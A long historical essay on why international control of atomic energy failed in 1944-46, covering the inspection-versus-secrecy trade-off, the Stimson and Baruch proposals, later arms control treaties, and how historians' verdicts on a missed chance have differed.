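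Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in several historical negotiations. Between the world wars the naval powers limited large warships without inspectors, because no country could hide a battleship under construction. They did not agree on limits for armies and aircraft, which were harder to tell from civilian manpower and aviation. British ministers opposed inspection partly because it would have revealed how low their military stocks were, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". In the 1990s Iraq obstructed inspectors even after it had suspended its weapons programmes. The sites it most wanted to protect included Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that both hid the programmes and guarded him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams.

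The evidence from Iraq is especially strong because captured recordings show Saddam and his officials discussing the danger in private. The evidence about early Soviet views is much thinner and comes from occasional public statements. Officials may also cite spying as an excuse to oppose a deal they dislike for other reasons, so it is hard to tell how often the trade-off was the real obstacle.

### The trade-off in 1946

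The United States would have needed extensive inspections to feel safe, because a single hidden bomb would have mattered far more in a world without bombs than in one with large arsenals, and the Americans could see very little of the Soviet Union on their own. Zaidi and Dafoe write that many policymakers were so sure of the American lead that they even opposed a programme to detect Soviet tests.

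Stalin's government could have tolerated very little inspection. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspection is most dangerous for a closed state whose relevant plants belong to the military or are tied to the regime's security. The Soviet bomb programme fitted this description closely, since Beria directed it and prisoners built many of its sites.

Soviet officials also had some reason to fear an attack. Several American generals, including Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay, favoured using force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum that Moscow accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic plants bombed. The American public did not want another war, and Truman did not plan one. But Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that there was no attack partly because the American government knew so little about the Soviet programme, and that reliable information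 might have started a serious debate about war. A survey under the Baruch Plan would have supplied some of that information.

A neutral inspectorate could report violations and keep everything else secret. Coe and Vaynman accept that this could remove the trade-off in principle, provided both sides trust the inspectors. The Soviet Union did not trust them, and its adviser Skobeltsyn expected that any international control body would probably be American in practice.

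The United States also had secrets to protect. Inspectors would have discovered that it had only nine atomic bombs, all unassembled. But it was a much more open country, private companies ran its atomic plants under contract, and the Soviet Union had no atomic bombs to attack those plants with. Inspection would have been less dangerous for the Americans, which may be why they found it easier to propose.

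Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have given Washington enough information without seeming a mortal threat to Moscow. Their argument is convincing for the survey the American plan required, but less certain for inspectors who stayed at a few known plants.

Later research by Vaynman helps explain the difference. In 2023 she and Tristan Volpe compared 24 kinds of weapons technology to see how dual use, meaning a mixture of civilian and military uses, affects arms control. They looked at how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use and how widely armed forces and industry use the technology. When the two uses look alike, inspectors have to look closely, and if the technology is also widespread, they see many other secrets in the process. Vaynman and Volpe found almost no agreements on technologies with both problems, such as drones and cyber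 weapons.

Nuclear technology has only the first of these problems. A plant that makes fuel looks much like one that makes bomb material, but there are few such plants and they do little else, so a state can let inspectors examine them without exposing the rest of its industry. Vaynman and Volpe's argument suggests that atomic energy was a fairly promising subject for inspection even in 1946, though they set political hostility aside and do not claim that technology decides the outcome. The American plan lost much of this advantage by starting with a search for ore, which might have taken foreigners into any region of the country.

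### Smaller agreements

A halt to atomic tests would have required no surveyors, but in 1946 nobody had a reliable way to detect tests from a distance. An American aircraft did collect debris from the Soviet test three years later. Countries could also have built bombs without testing the design, as the United States did with the uranium bomb it dropped on Hiroshima. A halt would have handicapped Soviet scientists more, because they had no working design and the Americans had two. Truman could have offered a halt by cancelling the Bikini tests, but mainly as a gesture of goodwill.

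The three Western leaders had suggested starting with an exchange of scientific information. The United States had already published much of what it could safely share. The Smyth Report, an official account of the bomb project by the physicist Henry Smyth, appeared on 12 August 1945, and the Soviet secret police had 30,000 copies printed in Russian. Zaidi and Dafoe write that the report was especially helpful to the Soviet programme. Most of what remained secret was practical knowledge of how to run the plants and build the weapons. Sharing it would have helped the Soviet Union build a bomb sooner, while an exchange confined to basic physics would not have limited either side's weapons work.

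Inspection without international ownership was a more substantial alternative, and the Soviet Union proposed a version in 1947. Countries could have kept their plants and let inspectors check that the plants made no fissile material for weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that a ban on producing this material is easier to monitor than a ban on turning it into bombs, because reactors and separation plants are large, slow and few, while the material could be made into bombs at many military bases. Inspectors at known plants would also have seen less of the country than the Authority's geologists would have.

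The Americans would then have had to accept the risk of undeclared plants. The Soviet Union had no bombs and, until December 1946, not even an experimental reactor, so a ban on new production would have made the American monopoly permanent unless the United States also gave up its bombs and the material it had already made. The arrangement therefore led back to the dispute about which side should move first.

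A limit on the number of bombs would have needed less inspection than abolition. But in 1946 the Senate would probably have rejected equal limits, because they would have allowed the Soviet Union to build up to the American level. Stalin would probably have rejected unequal limits because they would have formalized the American lead in a treaty.

### Was total control the only real protection?

Supporters of the American plan thought such compromises were worse than nothing, because countries would feel safe under a treaty that left their neighbours' plants in place. The argument is strong if the aim is a world without atomic bombs, where a small violation could decide a war. But total control would also have given only limited protection, since a government could still have seized the Authority's plants. The American plan offered a longer and clearer warning than rival plans, but it would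 have required the Soviet Union to accept much more intrusion.

The claim also depends on abolition being the only goal worth pursuing. An agreement that left some bombs in place could have slowed production, limited the number of countries that had them or made a surprise attack less likely. Governments later signed treaties to pursue those aims. But by then the United States and the Soviet Union both had bombs, and in 1946 most partial measures would have either preserved the American advantage or helped to end it.

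### What made the later agreements possible

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which opened in 1957, grew out of President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal. The agency was to promote peaceful uses of atomic energy and check that countries did not divert the help they received to weapons. It had no monopoly on mines or plants, and the American and Soviet weapons programmes continued outside its reach. Both governments could join because neither had to open its secret sites.

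The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 shows how negotiators worked around the trade-off. American, British and Soviet diplomats had tried to ban all nuclear tests, but instruments could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. By early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering two or three visits a year and the United States was asking for at least seven. They gave up on a complete ban and instead banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each country could detect for itself, while underground testing continued.

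Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted the agency's inspectors. Countries that already had them could keep them and did not have to admit inspectors, although they promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The United States and the Soviet Union shared an interest in preventing other countries from getting the bomb, and the treaty placed the burden of inspection on those countries.

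The agreements of May 1972 were the first to limit the two main arsenals. The United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of their long-range missile launchers for five years and limited each side to two missile-defence sites. Each monitored the other with its own satellites and other instruments rather than inspectors, and promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring.

Satellites were the most important technical change. In 1955 Khrushchev rejected Eisenhower's proposal that each country let the other photograph it from the air, calling it espionage. From 1960 American satellites photographed the Soviet Union without permission. Coe and Vaynman argue that improved satellite observation explains why a missile freeze proposed in 1964 failed but a similar agreement succeeded in 1972. The balance of forces must also have mattered, because in 1964 the Soviet Union had far fewer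 long-range missiles than the United States and a freeze would have locked in its inferiority. By 1972 it had caught up. Zaidi and Dafoe likewise list equal conventional and nuclear strength among the changes that might have made a bargain easier in the 1940s.

By 1972 each country could also have destroyed the other even after being attacked first. Some strategic arms agreements rest partly on both sides accepting this mutual vulnerability, according to War on the Rocks' *When the World's at Stake*. In terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, this vulnerability made both requirements for a deal easier to meet. A few hidden missiles would no longer have decided a war, so each side could tolerate less certain monitoring. Neither side could destroy all the other's missiles even if it knew where they were, so being observed was less dangerous.

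The 1972 arms limits also appealed to people who wanted different things. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) attributes the success of the treaty on missile defences to supporters who managed to pursue disarmament, stability and advantage at the same time. The Baruch Plan promised advantage to the United States first and disarmament only at the end, which gave the Soviet Union little reason to begin. To make the two countries equally vulnerable in 1946, the United States would have had to give up its bombs before it had any assurance about Soviet plans, or let the Soviet Union build its own.

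## Was there a better chance in 1944 or 1945?

In 1944 no country had an atomic bomb to give up, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were allies. Some people who believe governments missed a chance at international control therefore place it before Baruch's speech. Chace (1996), in *Sharing the Atom Bomb*, argues that Washington and Moscow might well have reached an agreement if Truman had taken the matter directly to Stalin in the autumn of 1945. Another possible chance came in the summer of 1944, when the physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to consult the Soviet Union before the bomb was ready.

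### Bohr's appeal to Churchill and Roosevelt

Bohr, a Danish Nobel laureate, escaped from German-occupied Denmark in 1943 and became an adviser to the bomb project. He thought the new weapon was so dangerous that it might bring governments together. In a memorandum of 3 July 1944, which the Nuclear Museum reproduces in part, he argued that early consultation among the wartime allies could create the confidence they would need to settle other disputes. He had met Churchill in May and saw Roosevelt in August.

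He proposed little beyond consultation. Zaidi and Dafoe note that he called for a full exchange of information, cooperation between scientists and some "guarantee of common security", but did not explain how anyone would check compliance, handle raw materials or dispose of existing plants. But Roosevelt did not need an inspection plan to raise the subject with Stalin.

However, Roosevelt did need Churchill's consent, because Britain and the United States had each promised in the Quebec Agreement of August 1943 not to give others information about the bomb unless both agreed, according to OSTI. Churchill rejected Bohr's arguments outright and was suspicious of his friendship with the Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitsa, who had invited Bohr to move to the Soviet Union. The Wilson Center's *Cold War International History Project Bulletin* (1994) describes the invitation as a humanitarian gesture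 to a friend in danger, and Bohr did not accept it.

Roosevelt encouraged Bohr in August but sided with Churchill three weeks later, when the two leaders met at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York. In their note of the conversation, they rejected telling the world about the bomb with a view to international control and agreed that full British-American collaboration should continue after the war. Churchill later enclosed the note for the Americans in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*. *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944) includes a further clause, absent from the official American text, calling for enquiries into Bohr's activities. Churchill told an aide that Bohr ought to be locked up, or at least warned that he was close to committing "mortal crimes".

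Even Roosevelt's advisers misunderstood what Bohr wanted. Vannevar Bush (1944), in *Bush's Memo of Conference*, recorded his belief that Bohr favoured using the bomb as a threat against Germany and having Britain and the United States control it after the war, which was nearly the opposite of what Bohr had proposed. Bush was one of the two or three officials best placed to support an approach to Moscow, but he didn't know that Bohr was asking for one.

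### Bush and Conant's advice

Bush and his colleague James Conant were already worrying about the same problem. On 22 September Roosevelt told Bush that he wanted to share everything about the bomb with Britain after the war. Bush feared that such a close partnership might damage relations with Russia, but he could not say so because Churchill's scientific adviser was in the room. Three days later, according to his *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), Bush told Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, that he was appalled at how little the president seemed to have thought the matter through.

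On 30 September Bush and Conant sent Stimson a memorandum. In it, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, the two men warned that other countries could catch up within four years, that the United States could not monopolise the raw materials, and that too much secrecy might start an arms race with the Soviet Union. They recommended sharing scientific information through an international organisation with powers of inspection, while keeping manufacturing and military details secret. Roosevelt had already rejected international control in a written agreement at Hyde Park less than two weeks earlier, but he had not shown it to any of his advisers, so Bush and Conant did not know about it.

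Their memorandum went further than Bohr's by mentioning inspection, but did not specify what inspectors would be allowed to see. Stimson was not ready to act on it. In December he advised Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union nothing without a "real quid pro quo", such as a more liberal Soviet government. Roosevelt died in April 1945 without having approached Stalin.

### What Stalin already knew

Stalin knew about the project despite the secrecy. Soviet agents had been reporting on British and American work since 1941, and partly in response Stalin started a small programme in late 1942 and early 1943. On 29 September 1944, the day before Bush and Conant finished their memorandum, the programme's scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, wrote to Lavrenty Beria about the "colossal" scale of the work abroad. He complained that the Soviet effort was still completely unsatisfactory and asked for more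 support, according to documents published by the Wilson Center.

The spying helps the case for an early approach in one way, because Roosevelt would have given away little by admitting that the project existed. His silence also gave Stalin evidence that his allies were hiding a weapon. Stimson told Roosevelt in December 1944 that the Soviet Union was spying on the project, though he believed its agents had learned nothing important. Kurchatov's complaint shows that Stalin had not yet put great resources into the bomb, so he would have had less to give up than in 1946.

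But an official announcement could also have hastened the Soviet programme. Stalin had ample intelligence in 1944 but did not expand the work as Kurchatov wished until Hiroshima showed that the bomb worked. If Roosevelt had told him in 1944 that American scientists expected to succeed, Stalin might have believed Kurchatov a year sooner. Bohr hoped that candour would reduce suspicion, but we have no Soviet document showing that Stalin would have taken it as a reason not to build a bomb.

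### Truman's remark at Potsdam

Truman knew almost nothing about the project when he became president. On 25 April 1945 Stimson told him, in *Memorandum discussed with the President* (1945), that the United States would probably have the weapon within four months but could not expect to remain the only country able to make it. The next good occasion to tell Stalin was the Allied conference at Potsdam, outside Berlin, in July.

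Stimson told British and Canadian officials on 4 July that if Truman said nothing there and the United States used the bomb a few weeks later, relations between the three main allies might suffer (Bundy and Makins, 1945, *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee*). He had advised Truman to judge the mood first. If the other talks were frank, Truman could say that the United States was working on an atomic weapon and would soon try to use it, and that if it worked, the allies would need to discuss how to handle it in the interests of peace. If Stalin asked for details, Truman could decline to give them.

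On 24 July, eight days after the Trinity test, Truman mentioned to Stalin at the end of a session that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. He did not say that it was atomic or propose discussing it. By Truman's account, Stalin said he was glad to hear it and hoped the Americans would make good use of it against Japan. Marshal Georgy Zhukov later wrote that Stalin told Molotov about the exchange that day and said they would have to get Kurchatov to speed things up.

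Truman would have lost almost nothing by speaking more frankly to Stalin, who evidently understood him anyway. Frankness might have made the bombing of Hiroshima less of an affront, but it would have achieved little more without an offer, and nobody had prepared one. Stimson's advice in early July would have committed Truman only to a later conversation, and at Potsdam Stimson himself doubted that the United States could safely share the bomb with a police state.

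### Stimson's direct approach

Stimson changed his mind soon after the war ended. Stimson (1945), in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, dated 11 September, gave up the idea of using the bomb to extract Soviet reforms. He now believed that demands of this kind would cause resentment and make control harder to achieve. He proposed that the United States, after consulting Britain, offer Stalin a deal:

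- the United States would stop improving and making bombs if the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to do the same;
- it would impound the bombs it already had, and none of the three would use one in war unless all three agreed;
- the three might also share the benefits of atomic energy for commercial and humanitarian purposes.

France and China could join later, and eventually the agreement would become part of the United Nations.

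Stimson thought it most important that the proposal come from the United States alone. He did not think the Soviet government would take seriously a plan from a conference full of small countries. A three-power agreement would also have avoided much of the later quarrel about the veto, because the Soviet Union would have had no hostile majority to fear.

Stimson thought delay would be dangerous. He feared that if the United States went on negotiating with the bomb "rather ostentatiously on our hip", Soviet distrust would grow and might damage relations beyond repair. He accepted that an early offer meant gambling on Soviet good faith and might help Stalin get a bomb slightly sooner. But he thought it mattered less whether the Soviet Union got the bomb in four years or twenty than whether it was a willing partner by then.

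Byrnes was pursuing the policy that Stimson feared. Chace reports that Byrnes expected the bomb to strengthen his position at a meeting of foreign ministers in London that September, even if he made no threats. At the meeting Molotov jokingly asked him whether he had an atomic bomb in his pocket, and the conference broke up without agreement. The outcome supports Stimson's belief that the bomb would not win concessions, though the ministers also disagreed about eastern Europe and Japan.

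### The cabinet meeting

Truman read the memorandum with Stimson on 12 September and agreed that "we must take Russia into our confidence", according to Chace. The cabinet discussed it on 21 September, Stimson's last day in office. The notes in the Truman Library's *Cabinet Meeting, Friday, September 21, 1945* (1945) record his argument that the United States had no secret to give away because "the secret will give itself away". Acheson supported him, but Treasury Secretary Fred Vinson and Navy Secretary James Forrestal opposed him.

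The cabinet argued about whether to give the Soviet Union the bomb, which Stimson had not proposed, instead of considering how to approach Stalin. The newspapers made the same mistake. The N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Bomb Secret* relayed a report that Henry Wallace wanted to reveal the secret to Russia and that the army and navy wanted to keep it until someone found an "antidote".

Truman asked those present for written opinions. In *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*, Patterson backed Stimson's plan and pointed out that it did not involve revealing how to make bombs. Acheson also recommended approaching Moscow directly, and warned that the Soviets would see the British, American and Canadian partnership as an alliance against them. He wanted the government to explain its aims to Congress first, and thought the talks could begin without disclosing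 much more than was already public.

On 3 October Truman told Congress that he would seek international arrangements, starting with Britain and Canada. A few days later he told reporters that the United States would not share its engineering knowledge, and that if other countries caught up, they would have to do it "on their own hook". He had not ruled out talks with Moscow but had no date for them, and Stimson had retired. Byrnes still opposed the idea. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Secretaries of State, War, and Navy* (1945) record him saying on 10 October that he had begged Stimson not to recommend international consultation and that he agreed most closely with Groves.

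Stimson's terms would have been easier for Stalin to accept than Baruch's. They required no foreign surveyors, no international ownership and no change to the Security Council veto. They would even have let him veto American use of the bomb, a term the Senate would have found very hard to approve. But they were easy to accept largely because they included no means of checking compliance. The Americans would have had to trust that Stalin had stopped his programme, and he would have had to trust them to keep their bombs impounded in the United States.

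By the time Stimson signed the memorandum, Stalin already had a substantial bomb project to stop, having set up a committee for it three weeks earlier. Stimson wrote that the Soviet effort might already have begun. Under Stimson's plan, Stalin could have signed the agreement, benefited from the American halt in production and continued his own work in secret.

### The November declaration

Byrnes had little time to prepare for the November talks with Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, and Mackenzie King of Canada, and he asked Bush for a plan. Bush proposed that countries first open their research laboratories to one another's scientists, then exchange practical information while the United Nations set up inspections, and finally promise to use atomic energy only for peaceful purposes. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful use in the final stage. According to OSTI,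 he wanted to begin by asking the Soviet Union to join Britain and the United States in proposing the UN agency.

Bush's plan addressed the main gap in Stimson's by including inspection and a sequence of steps. But the United States would have kept its bombs until the last stage, which introduced the problem that later divided the UNAEC.

In a separate paper for the talks, Groves and Bush suggested that the United States voluntarily arrange its fissile material so that it could not be used in bombs without a period of preparation. They wanted to remove the threat of sudden attack and thought the United States would give up little by doing so. The declaration of 15 November did not include the proposal, and American negotiators never offered a concession of this kind in 1946. Groves himself later did much to slow progress toward international control.

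In August, Attlee had thought that he, Truman and Stalin should discuss the bomb together. By November he preferred to go to the United Nations, and Chace writes that nobody at the conference suggested talks with the Soviet Union. The American, British and Canadian leaders announced their plan without consulting the Soviet government, whose consent they most needed. They also refused to share detailed industrial knowledge until there were enforceable safeguards. This must have looked to Moscow much like the combination Acheson had warned about.

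Byrnes was in Moscow with atomic energy on his agenda a month after the conference, so Chace goes too far in concluding that the conference ended any chance of a direct approach.

### Stalin agrees to a commission

Byrnes had changed his approach after London, where the bomb had gained him nothing. Zaidi and Dafoe describe how a State Department committee under Benjamin Cohen and Leo Pasvolsky revised Bush's plan for the Moscow conference in December, so that work on one stage could begin before the previous stage was complete. This could have given the Soviet Union something sooner, but it alarmed senators, who feared that the United States might reveal its secrets before inspection was working. Byrnes omitted important passages on stages from the proposal he presented, which annoyed Truman, and Byrnes had to restore them.

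The Soviet side accepted the UN commission and asked only that it be linked to the Security Council. Conant, who attended the conference as Byrnes's adviser, wrote to Bush that to everyone's surprise the Russians "didn't argue or talk back". He later recalled that at a dinner there Stalin rebuked Molotov for joking about the bomb and said the two countries should work together to see it used for peaceful purposes.

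These talks were the closest the Americans came to a direct discussion with Stalin, but they made little use of the opportunity. According to Chace, nobody asked about either government's atomic policy. Byrnes could have asked whether the Soviet Union would admit inspectors, or what it would want in return, but his government had not decided what to offer. At a cabinet meeting shortly before the conference, Truman said he did not know how many bombs the United States had, according to notes in the Truman Library.

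The easy agreement in Moscow is weak evidence that Stalin wanted international control. The commission he agreed to could only make recommendations, and he had secured a veto over what followed. He had also just heard Bohr's argument for control. In mid-November, the same week as the three-power declaration, a Soviet physicist working for Beria questioned Bohr in Copenhagen about the bomb. Bohr revealed no secrets but said that international control was the only defence against it. Beria sent Stalin a report of the conversation, which the Wilson Center has published.

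Stalin does not seem to have been persuaded by the argument. On 25 January 1946, the day after the General Assembly created the UNAEC, he told Kurchatov to stop working on a small scale and build the bomb "on a Russian scale", and promised him as much help as he needed. A cautious leader who hoped for an agreement might have given the same order, but by then Stalin had received an appeal from Bohr and an American proposal for talks, and neither had made him slow down.

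### How open was September 1945?

Stalin was less committed to a bomb in 1944 than he ever was later, but Churchill and Roosevelt would both have had to reverse a decision they had just made in order to approach him then. In September 1945 Truman only had to act on advice he said he accepted. He had specific terms from one secretary of war and the support of the next, and he could have sent an envoy to Moscow before the public learned of the Soviet spy ring in Canada. The most favourable period lasted only a few weeks, because King told Truman privately about the defector Gouzenko at the end of that month.

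This makes September 1945 the most open moment for an American offer. The memoranda and cabinet notes are good evidence that Truman had a real choice. The evidence that Stalin would have accepted effective control is very poor. No published Soviet document shows how he would have answered Stimson, and his behaviour over the following four months suggests that he would have agreed to talk while continuing to build a bomb.

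Stimson may still have been right that a private American approach would have caused less suspicion than a public plan backed by Britain and Canada. Truman would at least have learned earlier whether Stalin would let inspectors into the Soviet Union. If Stalin had seemed willing, diplomats could have worked on the details before Baruch and Gromyko took public positions. But if he had signed Stimson's terms without inspection, the first Soviet test would have ended the American monopoly and also revealed that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty.

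## Why do historians disagree about whether a chance was lost?

Some historians who say a chance was lost mean the 1946 talks, while others mean the private approach to Stalin that Stimson proposed in September 1945. Their verdicts have also shifted as governments opened their files, which Washington did mostly from around 1970 and Moscow only as the Soviet Union collapsed.

### From Soviet refusal to American terms

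According to OSTI, Truman and his senior officials already regarded the Soviet Union as the main obstacle to international control in the weeks after Hiroshima, before talks had begun. When the talks failed, early American accounts also blamed the Soviet Union, saying that the United States had offered to give up its monopoly but the Soviet Union had refused to accept effective inspection or part with its veto. As late as 1972, the preface to Wu's study for Congress called the Baruch Plan an "early, serious attempt" at control. *The Manhattan Project* gives the veto as the reason the Soviet Union would not support the plan, but adds that neither side "budged an inch".

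The dispute over the veto does not explain the Soviet refusal well. By December 1946 Gromyko had accepted majority votes in the control bodies for at least some decisions, but he still objected to much of the rest of the plan. Accounts that blamed the veto also assumed the American terms were fair.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had been hopeful about the Baruch Plan in 1946, came to doubt that it was fair. In a 1961 book he still thought the plan generous for a country with a nuclear monopoly, though he could see why Stalin's Russia had turned it down. By the end of the decade he was writing that Congress had insisted on clauses that the Russians were known to find unacceptable.

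Around the same time, the American government was releasing many of its papers from the 1940s, which let historians read what its negotiators had said in private. In *The Quest for Security* (1974), Barton Bernstein argued that American leaders sought safety through terms that left most of the early risk to the Soviet Union. He did not blame Washington alone, because he thought neither government would take the risks the other required. American scientists were the people best able to criticise the American plan, but Bernstein noted, as Zaidi and Dafoe report, that in 1946 they spent far more effort on winning civilian control of atomic energy at home than on analysing the plan.

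Gregg Herken's *The Winning Weapon* (1980) put more weight on the American atomic monopoly. In his account, U.S. officials expected the monopoly to last for years and to give them leverage over the Soviet Union in diplomacy, so they had little reason to bargain it away. In *The Baruch Plan and the Origins of the Cold War* (1982), Larry Gerber argued that Baruch's position was too rigid to be a credible attempt at agreement.

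Gerber's reading has good support in the American record. Hancock told his colleagues that he did not intend to compromise on the plan's basic principles. But all three historians had almost no Soviet documents, so although they could show that Washington never offered Stalin better terms, they could not show how he would have responded.

### The chance before the talks

Chace agreed that Baruch's changes were fatal to the 1946 plan, but he thought the real chance had been lost the previous autumn, when Truman let the United Nations take over a question that Stimson and Acheson wanted to settle with Moscow. He wrote that if the Soviet Union had responded to them, Hiroshima would have led to a balance of power instead of a balance of terror.

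Chace's case depends on how he reads Stalin. He quotes Stalin telling Kurchatov in August 1945 that Hiroshima had destroyed the "equilibrium" and that a Soviet bomb would "remove a great danger from us". Chace takes this to mean that Stalin was determined to have the bomb for as long as the Americans had it, and that an offer to end their monopoly might have changed his mind.

The same words can support the opposite conclusion. Under Stimson's terms, the United States would have locked its bombs away but kept its plants, its designs and the people who had worked with them. If Stalin saw a danger in the Americans being able to make bombs when his own scientists could not, the offer would have left most of that danger in place, and only a Soviet bomb would have restored the equilibrium.

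Chace also concedes more than his opening pages suggest. He accepts that any plan may have been doomed once Truman and Attlee had chosen the United Nations, and he cites a letter in which Stimson told Baruch that the time for Stimson's own approach had passed. He thinks the Acheson-Lilienthal Report still gave some hope, if the two powers had shown any real willingness to negotiate, but other historians doubt that they were willing. Chace's prediction of a milder Cold War is weaker still, because the two governments' quarrels over Germany and eastern Europe did not begin with the bomb.

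### The bomb as the cause

Craig and Radchenko, in *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* (2008), put less weight on either side's negotiators and argue that the weapon itself pushed the two states apart. As the Times Higher Education review sums up their view, neither government could accept even a 1 per cent chance of cheating, because a country that gave up its bombs might be at the mercy of one that secretly kept a few. Only an international authority with something like a government's powers could have reduced the risk that far, and neither state would give up so much sovereignty.

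The book reviewed in Bischof's *The Nuclear Age* (2010) is equally sceptical of the American and Soviet governments. The review quotes its judgement that the Baruch Plan "was never meant to be a serious proposal" that Moscow might accept. In the book's account, Stalin listened to Maxim Litvinov, a relatively moderate diplomat, and made a show of cooperating on international control because he could veto it in the Security Council.

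Some of their claims about American motives go further than the evidence. They suspect that J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI, leaked the Canadian spy story to stop international control. They also think Truman's government chose Baruch as a way out of the political trouble that followed, and Carew, another reviewer, calls this a decision to "torpedo" the Acheson-Lilienthal proposals. But Truman asked Baruch to serve on the day the report reached Byrnes, and Chace found no evidence that Truman ever read it carefully. Truman may have known roughly what it would propose, but Baruch's influence in the Senate is a simpler explanation for the choice.

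The two reviewers disagree about how reliable the book is. Bischof praises it for combining American documents with new Soviet sources, which he thinks gives it an authority that most American histories lack. Carew complains that it leans on secondary works and too often substitutes speculation and counterfactual reasoning for documented fact. The complaint about speculation is fair where the authors guess at someone's motives. But rejecting counterfactuals in general would rule out most of the debate, since a historian who says that Baruch wrecked the talks is claiming that they would have gone better without him.

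The main thesis explains why people who agreed on little else, such as the Joint Chiefs and Stalin, ended up unwilling to do without the bomb. However, it applies only to abolition. Governments have since signed many arms treaties that carried much more than a 1 per cent chance of cheating, but they kept enough weapons to survive if another party cheated.

### The verdict of 2021 and work since

Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the failure was overdetermined. They cite the strategic difficulty of moving to international control in safe stages with tolerable inspection, weak support in Washington, weaker support in Moscow, rising tension between the two, and confused policymaking. They think clearer and better-informed policy would probably not have produced an agreement, and that any agreement might quickly have broken down.

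Zaidi and Dafoe recommend Herken as the most detailed and reliable single source, and they take much of their account of American muddle from him. For Stalin they rely on Holloway, Craig and Radchenko, and Vladislav Zubok, a historian of Soviet foreign policy. These historians had Soviet evidence that Herken lacked, which may be why Zaidi and Dafoe accept much of his criticism of Washington but do not conclude that better American conduct would have led to success.

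Little new research on the question has appeared since. The most substantial is a 2024 book on Henry Wallace by Benn Steil, an economic historian at the Council on Foreign Relations, who used Russian archives. In *Was the Cold War Inevitable*, an essay on the same theme, Steil argues that the atomic talks never had any practical chance. He cites a draft decree that Beria sent Stalin by 21 June 1946, within about a week of Baruch's speech, ordering the production of atomic bombs, with the first to be ready for testing by 1 January 1948. He also quotes the Soviet foreign ministry, which on 27 December called the American plan "unacceptable in substance" but instructed Gromyko to discuss it point by point and insist on amendments, so that the Americans would take the blame if the talks broke down.

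The December instructions are strong evidence because they explain what Gromyko did three days later, when he told the UNAEC that he wanted to correct the American proposals item by item. To someone who had not seen the instructions, this might look like the start of a compromise. But the instructions do not prove that Moscow would have rejected every other plan.

Steil makes too much of the June decree. Zaidi and Dafoe note that Soviet engineers were still struggling in 1946 to build their first experimental reactor and to separate uranium on a large scale. Yet Steil says that by the time of the decree the Soviet programme had overcome all its technical hurdles and Stalin was sure he had a bomb in sight. The decree shows how committed Stalin was, but the first test came twenty months after the deadline it set.

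Steil also calls Gerber's argument unconvincing. He says that Baruch was always willing to negotiate within the UNAEC's mandate, which required effective safeguards, and that the Soviet Union never offered any. This is hard to reconcile with Hancock's remark, or with the Soviet proposals of June 1947, which provided for international inspectors. Steil can reasonably say that those inspectors would not have been enough, but that is a judgement about how good the Soviet offer was.

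The idea of a missed chance remains common among people who work on arms control. Kimball (2023), in *‘Oppenheimer’, the bomb, and arms control, then and now*, blames postwar American policy missteps for opening the way to the arms race. In Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable Nuclear Spies*, Gallagher suggests early opportunities to control the race may have been missed because the government shut scientists out of policymaking. Neither claim depends on new evidence about Stalin.

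### What divides them

| Work | Main question | Soviet evidence | Alternative it considers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early American accounts | Who refused? | Public statements | Soviet acceptance of the American plan |
| Bernstein, Herken and Gerber | Why did Washington offer such demanding terms? | Very little | More flexible American terms |
| Chace | What might an early approach have achieved? | A few of Stalin's reported remarks | Private talks in autumn 1945 |
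| Craig and Radchenko | How did the bomb affect both governments? | Soviet archives | Control strong enough to rule out cheating |
| Zaidi and Dafoe | Could control have succeeded? | Other historians' research | Better policymaking, or a very different world |
| Steil | Would another president have changed Soviet policy? | Soviet archives | Wallace as president |

Several of these verdicts can be true together. Baruch may have negotiated as rigidly as Gerber says, and a flexible negotiator might still have failed. A government can deserve blame for not trying even if the attempt would have failed, because it did not know that at the time. Much of the dispute between critics of Washington and critics of Moscow is about conduct, and it would continue even if everyone agreed that success was almost impossible.

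Soviet documents have done more to settle the argument about 1946 than the one about 1945. They record what Stalin did while the United States kept its atomic monopoly and proposed to keep it for years. Gerber's alternative, a more generous version of the Baruch Plan, is close enough to those events that the documents are strong evidence against it. Chace's critics have to infer Stalin's answer from his general behaviour, because nobody made the offer Chace describes.

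### Five changes to the record

The counterfactual that changes the record least is one in which Truman sends someone else to the UNAEC with the Acheson-Lilienthal Report as written. He could easily have done this, and according to Chace he later told Acheson that choosing Baruch was "the worst mistake I have ever made". The talks would have begun without the demand for automatic punishment of violators, which, as the Carnegie Endowment (2005) notes, went much further than the report's recommendations. The fight over the veto would also have been smaller. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that Baruch may have left himself little room to give way by telling the American public so often that the veto issue was vital. Another negotiator would have had more room and no reason to force a vote in December.

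But foreigners would still have surveyed Soviet territory and managed Soviet plants, and the United States would still have kept its bombs until a late stage. The Soviet foreign ministry called the American plan unacceptable in substance, and that substance came largely from the report. Chace thinks Groves may have endorsed the report only because he expected Moscow to refuse it. The Senate would also have received a treaty without the penalties that Baruch had added to make it safer for Americans. The negotiations would probably have been longer and more courteous, but would still have failed over ownership, inspection and stages.

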